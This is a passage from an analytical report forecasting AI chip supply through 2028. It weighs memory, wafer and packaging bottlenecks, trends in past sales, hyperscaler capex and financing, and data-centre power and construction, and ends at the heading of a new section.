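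The shortage spread to ordinary memory in 2026, which may slow the growth of HBM. Manufacturers make both kinds from the same type of wafer. They used to favour HBM because it was more profitable, but Chiam and colleagues found that profits on ordinary memory had caught up with those on HBM or even overtaken them. AI chip companies would have to pay more for additional HBM, and the price negotiations for 2027 would show how much more.

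Wafer supply also limits how much existing production memory makers can convert to HBM. Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM makes up about 9% of demand for memory bits in 2026. Because it takes three to four times more wafer space per bit than other memory, it needs 22% to 28% of memory wafers. Doubling HBM output twice more would take 88% to 111% of today's memory wafers. Memory makers can't free up that many by switching lines away from phones and PCs, so continued doubling to 2028 depends on new factories.

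The same figures give a rough ceiling on chip production. HBM demand for 2026 is about 35 billion gigabits, or 4.3 billion gigabytes, which is enough for 15 million chips with 288 GB each. If all were B300s, they would equal 38 million H100e. Actual output should be lower, because some packages fail and some HBM goes into slower chips.

### Wafers: a limit that arrived early

TSMC makes the processors themselves on silicon wafers 30 centimetres across. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's combined 5- and 3-nanometre production in 2023, and cited reports that these lines sometimes ran at as little as 70% of capacity. Dean reasoned that even if AI chip production doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40% of the existing capacity by 2027. But four doublings of 3% give 48%, or 27% if capacity also grew 15% a year, as Dean expected. Wafers would therefore not limit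 production until after 2027, when they would slow the growth in chip area from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year.

The evidence for 2025 suggests that packaging and memory limited AI chip production more than the supply of advanced wafers did. In March 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the four American designers had used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced processor wafers. Later revisions put the shares at 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for wafers. The designers could get more wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they already used most of the packaging and memory, so they had to wait for new capacity. Packaging was the tighter limit at first, with the four designers using 98–99% of it around the turn of the year. Their share fell to about 85% as TSMC expanded capacity, and by then HBM was scarcer.

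In 2026 wafers became scarce as well. Chiam and colleagues call N3 capacity one of the biggest constraints on AI chips, if not the biggest. They estimate that AI will use just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. These shares aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's 10%, because they leave out the 5-nanometre lines and include the networking chips and ordinary processors in AI data centres. The distinction between the 5-nanometre lines and N3 also explains where Dean's reasoning went wrong. Most AI chips in 2025 came from the 5-nanometre lines, while phones and PCs filled N3. Then Nvidia, Google and Amazon all moved their main chips to N3 at about the same time, joining AMD, so AI went from using a small share of the two processes combined to using a very large share of N3.

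N3 production has grown much faster than the 15% a year that Dean assumed for TSMC's advanced lines. Epoch AI's estimates imply about 100,000 N3 wafers a month in the second quarter of 2025, and TechNode (2026) reports a monthly capacity of 160,000 to 175,000 one year later, still too little to fill the orders. Some of the increase came from converting 5-nanometre equipment, so TSMC's total advanced capacity grew more slowly. In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, asked cloud companies whether electric power was limiting them, and Stratechery quotes him as saying they answered that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck".

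Phone makers are the main source of extra wafers in the short run. Chiam and colleagues calculate that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers for 2026, TSMC could make about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPUv7s, provided that enough memory and packaging were available. But TSMC can reassign those wafers only once. The rise in AI's share of N3 output from 60% to 86% would increase its wafer supply 1.4-fold in 2027 with no new factories. After that, taking every remaining wafer would add only another 16%.

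New N3 factories will help from 2027. A transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call in 张's *台积电法说会* gives these dates for mass production:

| Site | Start of N3 production |
|---|---|
| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second factory | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, additional factory | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second factory | 2028 |

Wei said on the call that TSMC normally stops adding capacity to a process once it reaches its target, but was making an exception for N3. TSMC also expects to more than double its yearly N2 capacity in 2027, which should draw phone chips away from N3. A new factory takes time to reach full output, though, so the two 2028 sites will add more in 2029 than in 2028. Dean's forecast of a slowdown after 2027 is still plausible, even though wafers became a constraint sooner than it allowed for.

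Sources disagree on whether packaging is still a problem. Chiam and colleagues thought in March 2026 that it was easing. In July, however, Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*), and Chen (2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*) found both wafers and packaging short in September. Both views can be right, because TSMC plans its packaging lines around the wafers it expects to have. Extra packaging would stand idle, so customers who want more chips find that both are full.

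### Using the method for 2027 and 2028

Lead times determine how far ahead factory plans can guide a projection. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive. TSMC's additional Tainan factory, announced in October 2026, should begin production in the first half of 2028. A new process takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production. So the supply of N3 wafers in 2027 is largely settled, while TSMC can still change its packaging capacity for 2028. Few firm plans extend beyond about three years.

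Within that period, knowing the bottleneck can give a better forecast than extending a trend. The American designers' use of HBM grew 2.6-fold in 2025, but extending that trend would ignore the fact that they had already bought nearly all the available HBM. The same problem will arise with AI's wafer supply once phones have left N3. When no single input is clearly scarce, the supply-side method has less of an advantage, and its result depends on rather arbitrary guesses about each factory process.

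The most common error with this method is to rely on plans that companies later raise. In January 2026 TSMC planned to invest up to $56 billion that year and expected sales to grow by nearly 30%, according to Longport. By July it had raised planned investment to between $60 billion and $64 billion. It raised its sales growth forecast to slightly above 40% in July and to 44% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). TSMC had also forecast annual growth in the mid-40s percent for its AI accelerator business, and Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* quotes Wei saying in October 2025 that the real figure was "a little bit better than that". Factory owners have reason to plan cautiously, because an empty factory is very expensive. Forecasters should assume that announced plans are low while demand exceeds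 supply, and drop that assumption if orders weaken.

The other common error is to keep tracking one bottleneck after another input has become the main constraint. Between late 2024 and early 2026, the main constraint shifted from packaging to memory and then, according to Chiam and colleagues, to N3 wafers. Companies also work around shortages. Nvidia has used Amkor, an outside packaging firm, for some H200s, and Google and Amazon are adopting Intel's packaging technology for some of their chips. A model that tracked only CoWoS would leave out those chips.

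If the packaging plans hold and performance per unit of area keeps growing 1.35-fold a year, annual production will grow about 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.9-fold in 2028. Using Dean's wafer limit of 1.25-fold instead of the packaging plan gives 1.7-fold for 2028. However, TSMC now expects its packaging capacity at the end of 2026 to be about 35% above what Dean's reported plan implied. A similar overshoot by the end of 2028 would raise that year's growth to about 2.25-fold, but only if wafers and memory kept up. Wei would not predict when supply will catch up. *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026) reports that he said in October that customers kept raising their orders as TSMC expanded, so he couldn't tell whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow.

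## Projecting growth from past chip sales

A projection from factory plans needs a figure for every input, and many of those figures are announced targets or market talk. The trend method skips the causes and extends the sales record. An analyst takes the H100e that manufacturers sold in each quarter, plots the logarithm of those amounts against time, fits a straight line and continues it. Steady percentage growth makes a curve on an ordinary chart but a straight line on a logarithmic one. If A is the amount sold in a quarter and t is the time in years, the line is

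**ln A = a + b × t**

The yearly growth factor is then e^b, and the doubling time in months is 12 × ln 2 ÷ b. For example, a slope of b = 0.92 means 2.5-fold growth a year and a doubling every nine months.

### The starting date

In January 2026 Epoch AI fitted such a line to sales since the start of 2022. Quarterly additions had grown 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months (six to eight). In October, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Juniewicz and You, 2026) put growth since 2024 at about 2.5-fold a year, after a surge of roughly sixfold in 2023. Manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. Annual sales in 2028 would be about 200 million H100e if they grew 2.5-fold a year, and about 470 million if they grew 3.3-fold.

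The growth rates in this table all come from fitting lines to the January data, up to September 2025. A later starting date lowers the rate even though the data are the same, so a lower rate doesn't by itself show that growth slowed between January and October.

| First quarter in the fit | Number of quarters | Growth a year, all makers | Growth a year, Nvidia and Google only |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 14 | 3.9-fold | 3.6-fold |
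| January–March 2023 | 11 | 3.8-fold | 3.4-fold |
| January–March 2024 | 7 | 2.7-fold | 2.9-fold |

The last column is included because the figures for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024, so their chips enter the total all at once and make the earlier growth look faster. Epoch AI judged the effect on its growth rate to be minimal, but in the fit from 2022 the effect appears to be about 0.4, or a third of the apparent drop from 3.9 to 2.7.

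None of the all-maker fits gives the published growth rate of 3.3, probably because Epoch AI counted the last quarter of 2025 as a full quarter when its data were incomplete. The January data included only about a month of Nvidia's and Google's chips for that quarter and none of AMD's, so the total was 1.5 million H100e, compared with 3.9 million the quarter before. If we also count the partial quarter as a full one, the growth rate since 2022 falls from 3.9 to 3.4, with an interval of 2.8 to 4.0, very close to what Epoch AI published. If that is the explanation, growth slowed more sharply after 2023 than the two headline rates suggest.

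The interval measures the uncertainty in the slope only if sales follow one straight line, with independent errors in each quarter. For the 14 complete quarters it runs from 3.5 to 4.3, which excludes the growth rate since 2024. But the errors are not independent. Sales were below the line for three quarters up to March 2023, above it for the next eight, and below it again for the last two. Some of this pattern comes from how Epoch AI converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar ones, which spreads each set of accounts over two quarters, but most of it is a real bend in the trend. By July to September 2025, sales were 23% below the line, so a forecast that continued the line would have started too high and then risen too fast.

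Growth may have slowed again since 2024. Epoch AI found some evidence of this, but it was not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia reports Rubin sales. With only about ten quarters of data, the test could easily miss a moderate slowdown.

Manufacturers sold about 9 million H100e in the year to mid-2025, which brought the total sold to about 12 million. If that total then grew 2.6-fold in a year, they sold roughly another 19 million, slightly more than twice as much as the year before.

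A lull is plausible too, because sales have grown in bursts. Growth of 2.5-fold a year is about 26% a quarter. In the January data, sales rose about 40% in each of the two quarters when Blackwell first arrived in volume, and then only 12% in the spring of 2025. Projections based on a single quarter's growth would have ranged from 1.6-fold to 4.2-fold a year. Rubin could bring another burst, so 2.5-fold still seems a fair central estimate for the near term, with about 2.1-fold as a low case.

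### Stock and additions after a surge

The January fit used quarterly sales, but Epoch AI described the result as growth in total available computing capacity. The two growth rates were close in 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that total capacity roughly tripled and additions grew 2.7-fold. They differ much more when sales slow down after a surge.

The table starts from a stock of 20 million H100e, including 13 million that manufacturers added in the last year, which is roughly the position at the end of 2025. It shows the next three years if additions grow 2.5-fold a year, and if they grow only 1.6-fold. Amounts are in millions of H100e and assume that no chips retire.

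| Year | Additions (2.5-fold) | Stock | Growth in stock | Additions (1.6-fold) | Stock | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 20 | | 13 | 20 | |
| 1 | 32.5 | 52.5 | 2.63-fold | 20.8 | 40.8 | 2.04-fold |
| 2 | 81.3 | 133.8 | 2.55-fold | 33.3 | 74.1 | 1.82-fold |
| 3 | 203.1 | 336.9 | 2.52-fold | 53.2 | 127.3 | 1.72-fold |

The stock grows faster than additions in both cases. The formula for the next year's growth shows why:

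**growth in stock = 1 + growth in additions × (last year's additions ÷ stock)**

After the surge, 65% of the stock is less than a year old. If sales grow 1.6-fold the next year, the stock grows 1 + 1.6 × 0.65 = 2.04-fold. Even if sales stayed at 13 million, the stock would still grow by 65% in the first year. An analyst who watches only the stock will be late to notice a slowdown in sales, and one who applies the stock's recent growth rate to future sales will overestimate them.

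Dean projects a stock of 100 million H100e at the end of 2027 (year 2 in the table), which is between the table's two cases. Starting from 20 million, the stock would reach that level if additions grew about 2.03-fold a year, well below the fitted 2.5.

### Arithmetic speed and capacity to run agents

The growth rates so far count 8-bit operations per second. Growth looks much faster if we count how much work the chips can do for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks in many steps. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both are growth rates of the stock, so the 4.6 is comparable to the 2.6, not to the 2.5 for additions.

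The 4.6 comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index in November 2026. An H100e reflects only arithmetic speed, while the index also includes memory and communication between chips.

Memory and the connections between chips matter when running a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's numbers from memory, and if the memory is slow, the arithmetic units sit idle. Agents need more memory because they build up long histories that also have to be stored there. The largest models don't fit on one chip, so the chips running them must constantly exchange partial results.

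Recent hardware has improved more in these respects than in arithmetic. A B300 has 2.5 times the 8-bit speed of an H100 but 3.6 times the memory. Nvidia's fastest links connect eight chips in its standard H100 servers and 72 in its large Blackwell systems. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say that gains in inference performance can be much larger than gains in raw speed, and that Epoch AI built the index to capture such differences between chips.

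Li's two growth rates also show how much better the new chips were. If the world had one unit of 8-bit compute and one unit of agent capacity in mid-2025, a year later it had 2.6 units of compute and 4.6 units of agent capacity. The new chips therefore added 1.6 units of compute and 3.6 units of agent capacity, which is 2.25 times as much agent capacity per unit of compute as the older chips had.

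But part of this gain happens only once, as new chips come to make up most of the stock. If the next year's chips have the same ratio of 2.25 and compute grows 2.6-fold again, agent capacity will grow about 3-fold. To keep growth at 4.6-fold, Rubin and competing chips would have to improve much on Blackwell's ratio.

The growth rate of 8-bit compute is better for projecting the size of training runs, because training processes a lot of text at once and keeps the arithmetic units busy. Reinforcement learning is a partial exception, because the model learns from many attempts at a task, and generating those attempts is inference. The index's growth rate is better for projecting how many agents the world's chips can run.

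The index is also the better guide to whether supply will meet demand. Even fast growth may not be enough, because Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), written before the index existed, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. Neither rate is suitable for questions about factories, because part of the growth comes from faster chips rather than more silicon.

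### One demand shock in four years

The main objection to the trend method is that the sales record is short and includes one large shock. After ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100. Nvidia's compute revenue, as compiled by Epoch AI, rose from $11.3 billion in the year to January 2023 to $38.9 billion the next year and $102.3 billion the year after. Epoch AI warned in May 2026 that there was not enough evidence for stable trendlines, noting that Nvidia's AI sales had jumped in 2023 before settling at growth of around 70% a year.

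A single jump in sales can distort the fit considerably. Suppose sales grew 2.5-fold a year for four years, apart from one threefold jump exactly halfway through. A straight line fitted to all sixteen quarters would show growth of 3.8-fold a year. That is almost the rate the real data give from 2022, but in this example it would be far too high a forecast, because the jump won't happen again.

Starting the fit in 2024 removes the jump but leaves less than three years of data, with only one major change of Nvidia chip generation. The older Epoch AI count of Nvidia's chips goes back to 2019 and shows growth of 2.3-fold a year. It is not a clean test, because it measures the stock of chips rather than additions and also includes the 2023 surge. Still, its growth rate is much closer to 2.5 than to 3.3.

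An advantage of this method is that sales data already reflect every bottleneck so far. If a chip was never finished because TSMC lacked packaging capacity or SK Hynix had no memory left, it isn't in the sales figures. The data also reflect export controls, production delays, and the ways companies got around them. Someone forecasting from factory inputs must account for each of these separately and can easily miss one. Dean, for example, did not expect wafers to run short before 2028. Fitting a growth rate to past sales doesn't require listing the bottlenecks, and the resulting factor of 2.5 is consistent with the 2–3-fold growth that Epoch AI infers from capital expenditure.

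This defence is convincing for about a year ahead, while the same suppliers and shortages will probably still determine the growth rate. It is much weaker for 2028. The shortage of N3 wafers became serious only in 2026, after most of the quarters used to estimate the 2.5.

The packaging plans, combined with steady gains in chip performance, implied growth of about 2.2-fold in 2027 and 1.9-fold in 2028, or 4.2-fold over the two years, compared with 6.25-fold if the trend in past sales continues. The lower figure seems the better starting point because it reflects limits that had little effect on past sales. A forecaster who prefers the trend should be able to explain where the extra wafers and memory would come from.

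## Checking the growth against money and electric power

Someone has to pay for the projected chips, and data centres need enough electricity to run them. Converting H100e into dollars and gigawatts therefore gives two checks on a growth rate, whether it came from factory plans or past sales. The conversion factors are uncertain by about a third, but extending a growth rate to 2028 can produce a much larger error.

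### What a growing budget buys

The money check is a multiplication:

**growth in additions = growth in capex × growth in compute per dollar**

Epoch AI finds that the large cloud companies' capex has grown about 70% a year, and that a dollar has historically bought about 30% more compute each year. Together, these rates imply about 2.2-fold annual growth (1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2), but the world's compute stock nearly tripled in 2025.

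Additions grew more slowly than the stock but still rose about 2.7-fold that year, so compute per dollar of capex must have risen almost 1.6-fold (2.7 ÷ 1.7). Blackwell chips account for some of this increase. In the third quarter of 2025, a B300 cost about $17,000 per H100e, while an H100 or H200 cost $25,000, so buyers who switched got nearly 50% more compute for their money.

The companies also spent a larger share of their capex on AI. Capex includes warehouses, ordinary servers and land, so AI spending can grow faster than the total. Dean expected AI servers to rise from 55% to 70% of Microsoft's spending between 2024 and 2025, and from 42% to 58% of Google's. The share can't keep rising this fast for long. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026 a 36% increase over 2025* (2025) put AI at roughly 75% of the biggest companies' 2026 capex, so the share can grow by at most another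 third. The 2.2 is therefore a better guide to 2027 and 2028 than the growth in 2025.

### Pricing a year's chips

Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical cost of a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion up front, plus $0.9 billion a year in operating costs. The gigawatt is IT power, and Epoch AI assumes that the site contains only Nvidia GB200 systems and gets all its electricity from the grid.

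To use this figure, an analyst needs to know how much power an H100e takes. Dean allows 750 watts for 2025. OpenAI's disclosures show that its data centres grew by 1.3 gigawatts that year, and Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew by about 1.3 million H100e, which implies about 1,000 watts each. Both wattages appear to include cooling and other building loads, which add about 14% to IT power. Removing them leaves 660 to 880 watts.

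Manufacturers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025. At 660 to 880 watts each, these need 8.6 to 11.4 gigawatts of IT power. That much capacity would cost $325 billion to $435 billion.

That is close to what the companies had available. IEEE ComSoc's figures imply Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle spent about $440 billion in 2025. If 75% of that went to AI, and if their share of the world's AI spending matched their 71% share of its compute, the world spent about $465 billion on AI. The estimate should come out a little high, because Google's TPUs are much cheaper per H100e and the AI share was probably below 75% in 2025. We already know these chips were bought, so the agreement mainly shows the conversion works.

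Growth of 2.5-fold in 2026 would mean 32.5 million H100e, costing $0.8 trillion to $1.1 trillion. The same method gives a world budget of at least $770 billion, and Epoch AI expected AI capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion that year. The trend is affordable in 2026, but with little money to spare.

### Capex in 2026 and the plans for 2027

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. That is also 84% of their total for 2024, which puts the 2024 total at about $250 billion. If they spend $730 billion in 2026, the middle of their guidance, their capex will have grown 1.7-fold a year for two years, as the formula assumes.

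The table shows each company's guidance, as recorded by Fitzgerald, and its reported free cash flow for the third quarter. Free cash flow is operating cash flow (what a business takes in from customers after paying its bills) minus capex.

| Company | 2026 capex, January plan | 2026 capex, October plan | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
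| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion | −$26.1 billion |

Outside forecasts had started even lower. The Next Web (2026) reports that Wall Street's consensus for the year's AI capex rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Forecasters also underestimated TSMC's factory plans.

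The companies have so far given few figures for 2027. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase, while Meta has put off giving guidance. Fitzgerald thinks $1 trillion for the four is likely, and the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉*, reports an industry expectation of $1.3 trillion. These totals would be 1.4 and 1.8 times the 2026 figure. If each dollar buys 30% more compute than in 2026, the compute added in 2027 would be 1.8 to 2.3 times the amount added the year before.

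However, the 30% may be too high. Memory has become scarcer and more expensive, and the hourly rent for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026. If a dollar buys no more compute in 2027 than in 2026, even $1.3 trillion buys only 1.8 times as much.

### Spending more than the business brings in

In June 2026 Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of the four companies and Oracle. Capex was growing 70% a year and operating cash flow 23%. At those rates, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

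Capex overtook operating cash flow on time, or slightly early. Ehsan (2026), in *Big Tech Now Spends More on AI Than It Brings In*, counts $556.9 billion of capex by the five companies in the first nine months of the year, against $542.9 billion of operating cash flow. The $14 billion deficit follows a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier, and capex had never before exceeded operating cash flow in data going back to 2011. Advisor Perspectives (2026) dates the crossing to the second quarter.

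Alphabet's and Meta's free cash flow turned negative sooner than the trends implied. Epoch AI's trend lines projected this for around the start of 2027 at Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 at Meta. It happened in the second quarter of 2026 at Alphabet and the third quarter of 2026 at Meta. One-off costs lowered Alphabet's third-quarter figure, but even without its $5.2 billion European fine, its free cash flow would have been negative by almost $4 billion.

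The companies have made up the difference by giving less to shareholders and raising more money from outside. The five cut share buybacks by 83%, to $13.6 billion over the nine months. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and in October Microsoft sold $25 billion of bonds, its first dollar bonds since 2017.

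This does not mean the companies are running out of money. All five were still profitable when Epoch AI made its forecast, and Meta still has over $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). But they now depend on investors to keep capex growing at 70% a year, whereas in 2025 they did not.

### Will investors keep paying?

The best evidence that investors will finance this growth is a case study, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). In November 2025 Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan while its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had since provided for the plan.

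About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the debt, and if it stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of the debt. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest part of that $30 billion but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom doesn't back.

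The other $15.2 billion is for building five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent them for Anthropic's use, and Google has promised to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack can't pay. The two sets of loans come to roughly $45 billion per gigawatt, somewhat more than the $38 billion in Epoch AI's cost model.

Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth at the leading developers. That seems right for 2027. Investors committed much of the money before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. By May 2026 that revenue had passed an annual rate of $47 billion, so similar loans should now be easier to get. Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, intend to finance more than 20 gigawatts with such loans through 2028.

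The case is weaker evidence for 2028. Lenders took on only 13% of the TPU debt without a supplier's guarantee. At the same price, 20 gigawatts would require nearly $700 billion, and Google, one of the two guarantors, was already spending more than its operations brought in. Google and the other guarantor, Broadcom, also earn money from AI, so lower-than-expected AI revenue could put them in difficulty at the same time as Anthropic.

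Investors have started to hesitate. Meta's shares fell 7% after its October results, and Alphabet's fell more than 12% in a day even though its cloud revenue had doubled. Yicai reports that S&P Global Ratings expects six large AI spenders to have negative free cash flow in both 2026 and 2027, with no recovery until 2029. Smaller cloud companies have fewer financial resources to draw on, and The Information describes capital as the main bottleneck in the build-out.

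If investors refused to let the gap widen, capex could grow only as fast as operating cash flow, about 23% a year. With compute per dollar improving 1.3-fold a year, growth in compute additions would slow to about 1.6-fold a year (1.23 × 1.3). At that rate of improvement, additions would fall only if the companies cut capex by more than 23%. That looks unlikely for 2027, since Alphabet alone had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, though these stretch over several years.

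### How much power AI uses

Dean projected that the world's AI data centres would need 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025, 29 at the end of 2026 and 62 at the end of 2027. The power that new chips use per H100e falls from 750 watts in 2025 to 700 in 2026 and 550 in 2027. Most of the increase in 2027 comes from 60 million new H100e at 550 watts each, or 33 gigawatts.

No one has measured the world total precisely. In July 2026 Epoch AI put it at "tens of gigawatts", comparable to New York state. Published figures also differ because they measure different things. Epoch AI distinguishes the power used by the AI chips alone, by whole servers, by all computing equipment (IT power) and by the entire building. A site with 1 gigawatt of IT power needs about 1.14 gigawatts for the whole building at its peak. It rarely runs at its peak, and at the 71% utilisation in Epoch AI's cost model it draws 0.81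 gigawatts on average. A newspaper could therefore correctly report the site's power as 1, 1.14 or 0.81 gigawatts.

The same ambiguity affects costs. Epoch AI earlier estimated that a typical data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, but about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-building power. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that a gigawatt can cost up to $50 billion. Multiplying a cost per gigawatt by a power figure is valid only if both use the same kind of gigawatt.

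Dean's totals are for whole buildings at peak. The table compares them with totals derived from chip sales, which assume that chips enter use one quarter after sale. The low end of each range uses Dean's watts per H100e. The high end starts from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts for about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, then adds 1,000 watts for each new H100e in 2026 and 800 watts for each in 2027.

| End of year | Dean: million H100e | Dean: gigawatts | Running, from sales data: million H100e | Gigawatts needed |
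|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 | 15 | 16 | 12–18 |
| 2026 | 40 | 29 | about 40 | 28–42 |
| 2027 | 100 | 62 | not yet known | 61–90, for Dean's 100 million |

Dean's figure is in the middle of the range for 2025 but near the bottom for 2026 and 2027. The high end is partly an estimate, because Epoch AI calculated OpenAI's compute from its power and the specifications of Nvidia's chips. The high end still suggests that Dean allowed too little for everything in a data centre besides the chips.

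### Getting the power to the site

These amounts look manageable for the United States as a share of national supply. Dean places about 50 of the 60 gigawatts there, which is roughly 3.5% of the country's projected generating capacity. Most other countries would struggle to supply this much power. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, 30 gigawatts would be about 25% of Japan's power supply, half of France's and 90% of Britain's.

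The American percentage is less reassuring when AI's growth is compared with the growth in electric capacity. Dean expected the country's capacity to rise from 1,280 to 1,350 gigawatts by the end of 2027. If AI's use there rose from about 8 gigawatts to 50, AI would take about 60% of the increase.

An AI developer also needs the power in one place and on time. Epoch AI's case study stresses that a site with an existing large grid connection is worth far more than an empty field, because the permits and connection work are done. Anthropic and Fluidstack used several site developers partly so that they could build on several such sites at once.

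Where the grid can't deliver in time, companies can generate electricity on site, and the numbers favour doing so even at a high price. Epoch AI's one-gigawatt data centre costs about $8.5 billion a year to own and run, counting the cost of capital. Its electricity, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, comes to

1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 per kWh ≈ $0.6 billion

or 7% of the total. Doubling the price of power would add another 7%. Leaving the finished site idle for a year would waste about $7.6 billion in capital costs, as much as thirteen years of electricity. Companies have therefore favoured states such as Texas, which have plenty of natural gas and fewer regulatory obstacles.

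On-site generation needs its own equipment, which also has to arrive in time. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports a breakdown by the broker Bernstein in which generators and turbines make up about 6% of a data centre's cost and transformers about 5%. Despite this small share, a missing transformer can delay the rest of the data centre.

### Construction and the largest sites

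Companies have built some of the largest AI data centres from empty land in under two years. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had no working AI chips in June 2025 and about 510,000 H100e in May 2026. Meta's Hyperion is slower, with work under way by December 2024 and the first phase due in January 2028.

Since 2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. The record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. Dean's world total has to double each year, so the largest sites have been growing fast enough to match it.

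A list of sites is a better test than the record, since one giant campus is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. In June 2026, Epoch AI published planned dates for about 50 sites. Together, the sites come to roughly 9 million H100e at the end of that month and 27 million on 1 January 2028. That is 3.1-fold growth in 18 months, or 2.1-fold a year. The true figure could be higher, because the list leaves out sites announced later and some large OpenAI projects without opening dates.

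But about 11 million of the 27 million H100e are due between October 2027 and 1 January 2028. This capacity includes Hyperion (3.7 million), most of a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, and most of OpenAI's campus in the United Arab Emirates. If all of this capacity came one quarter late, the listed sites would have 16 million H100e at the end of 2027, and their growth would fall from 2.1-fold to 1.5-fold a year.

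Delays of this kind are already happening. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion in October because other companies delivered data centre capacity late, even though it had the cash to pay for that capacity. Alderson, a technology commentator, argues that people often mistake such delays for a lack of finance, when most come from shortages of power, chips, memory and construction workers.

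### Three growth paths for 2027 and 2028

The next table applies both checks to three growth paths for annual additions, starting from 32.5 million H100e in 2026. Capex is for the four largest spenders, assuming they start from $730 billion, keep the same share of the world's purchases and get 30% more compute per dollar each year. New power is for whole buildings worldwide, at 550 to 800 watts per H100e, though chips sold in 2028 may need less.

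| Path | Growth in additions, 2027 and 2028 | Capex, 2027 and 2028 | New power, 2027 and 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales trend continues | 2.5-fold, 2.5-fold | $1.4 trillion, $2.7 trillion | 45–65 GW, 112–163 GW |
| Packaging plans hold | 2.2-fold, 1.9-fold | $1.2 trillion, $1.8 trillion | 39–57 GW, 75–109 GW |
| Capex grows only with cash flow | 1.6-fold, 1.6-fold | $0.9 trillion, $1.1 trillion | 29–42 GW, 46–67 GW |

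The sales trend is just about possible in 2027, since $1.4 trillion is not far above the $1.3 trillion that the industry expects. In 2028 it fails both checks. If the five companies' operating cash flow keeps growing 23% a year, it will reach about $1.1 trillion, and the four spenders would need another $1.6 trillion that year. They would also need more new power than Dean expected all the world's AI to be using at the end of 2027. The trend would be believable in 2028 only if AI revenue rose dramatically and construction became much faster.

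The packaging path fits the spending expected for 2027. For 2028, the companies would need about $700 billion in outside funding, and the power added each year would have to nearly double again. Neither check rules out 1.9-fold growth in 2028, but both make it look more like an optimistic case than a central one.

The slowest path is probably too low for 2027, because it implies that the four companies would spend less than the $1 trillion Fitzgerald considers likely. It becomes more plausible in 2028 if lenders pull back, or if the big sites due at the end of 2027 are late and companies have nowhere to put more chips. Companies can build a large site in under two years, so they can still start many of the data centres for late 2028 in early 2027. The list of sites under construction should therefore narrow the range within a few months.

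## Estimating how much compute one developer uses

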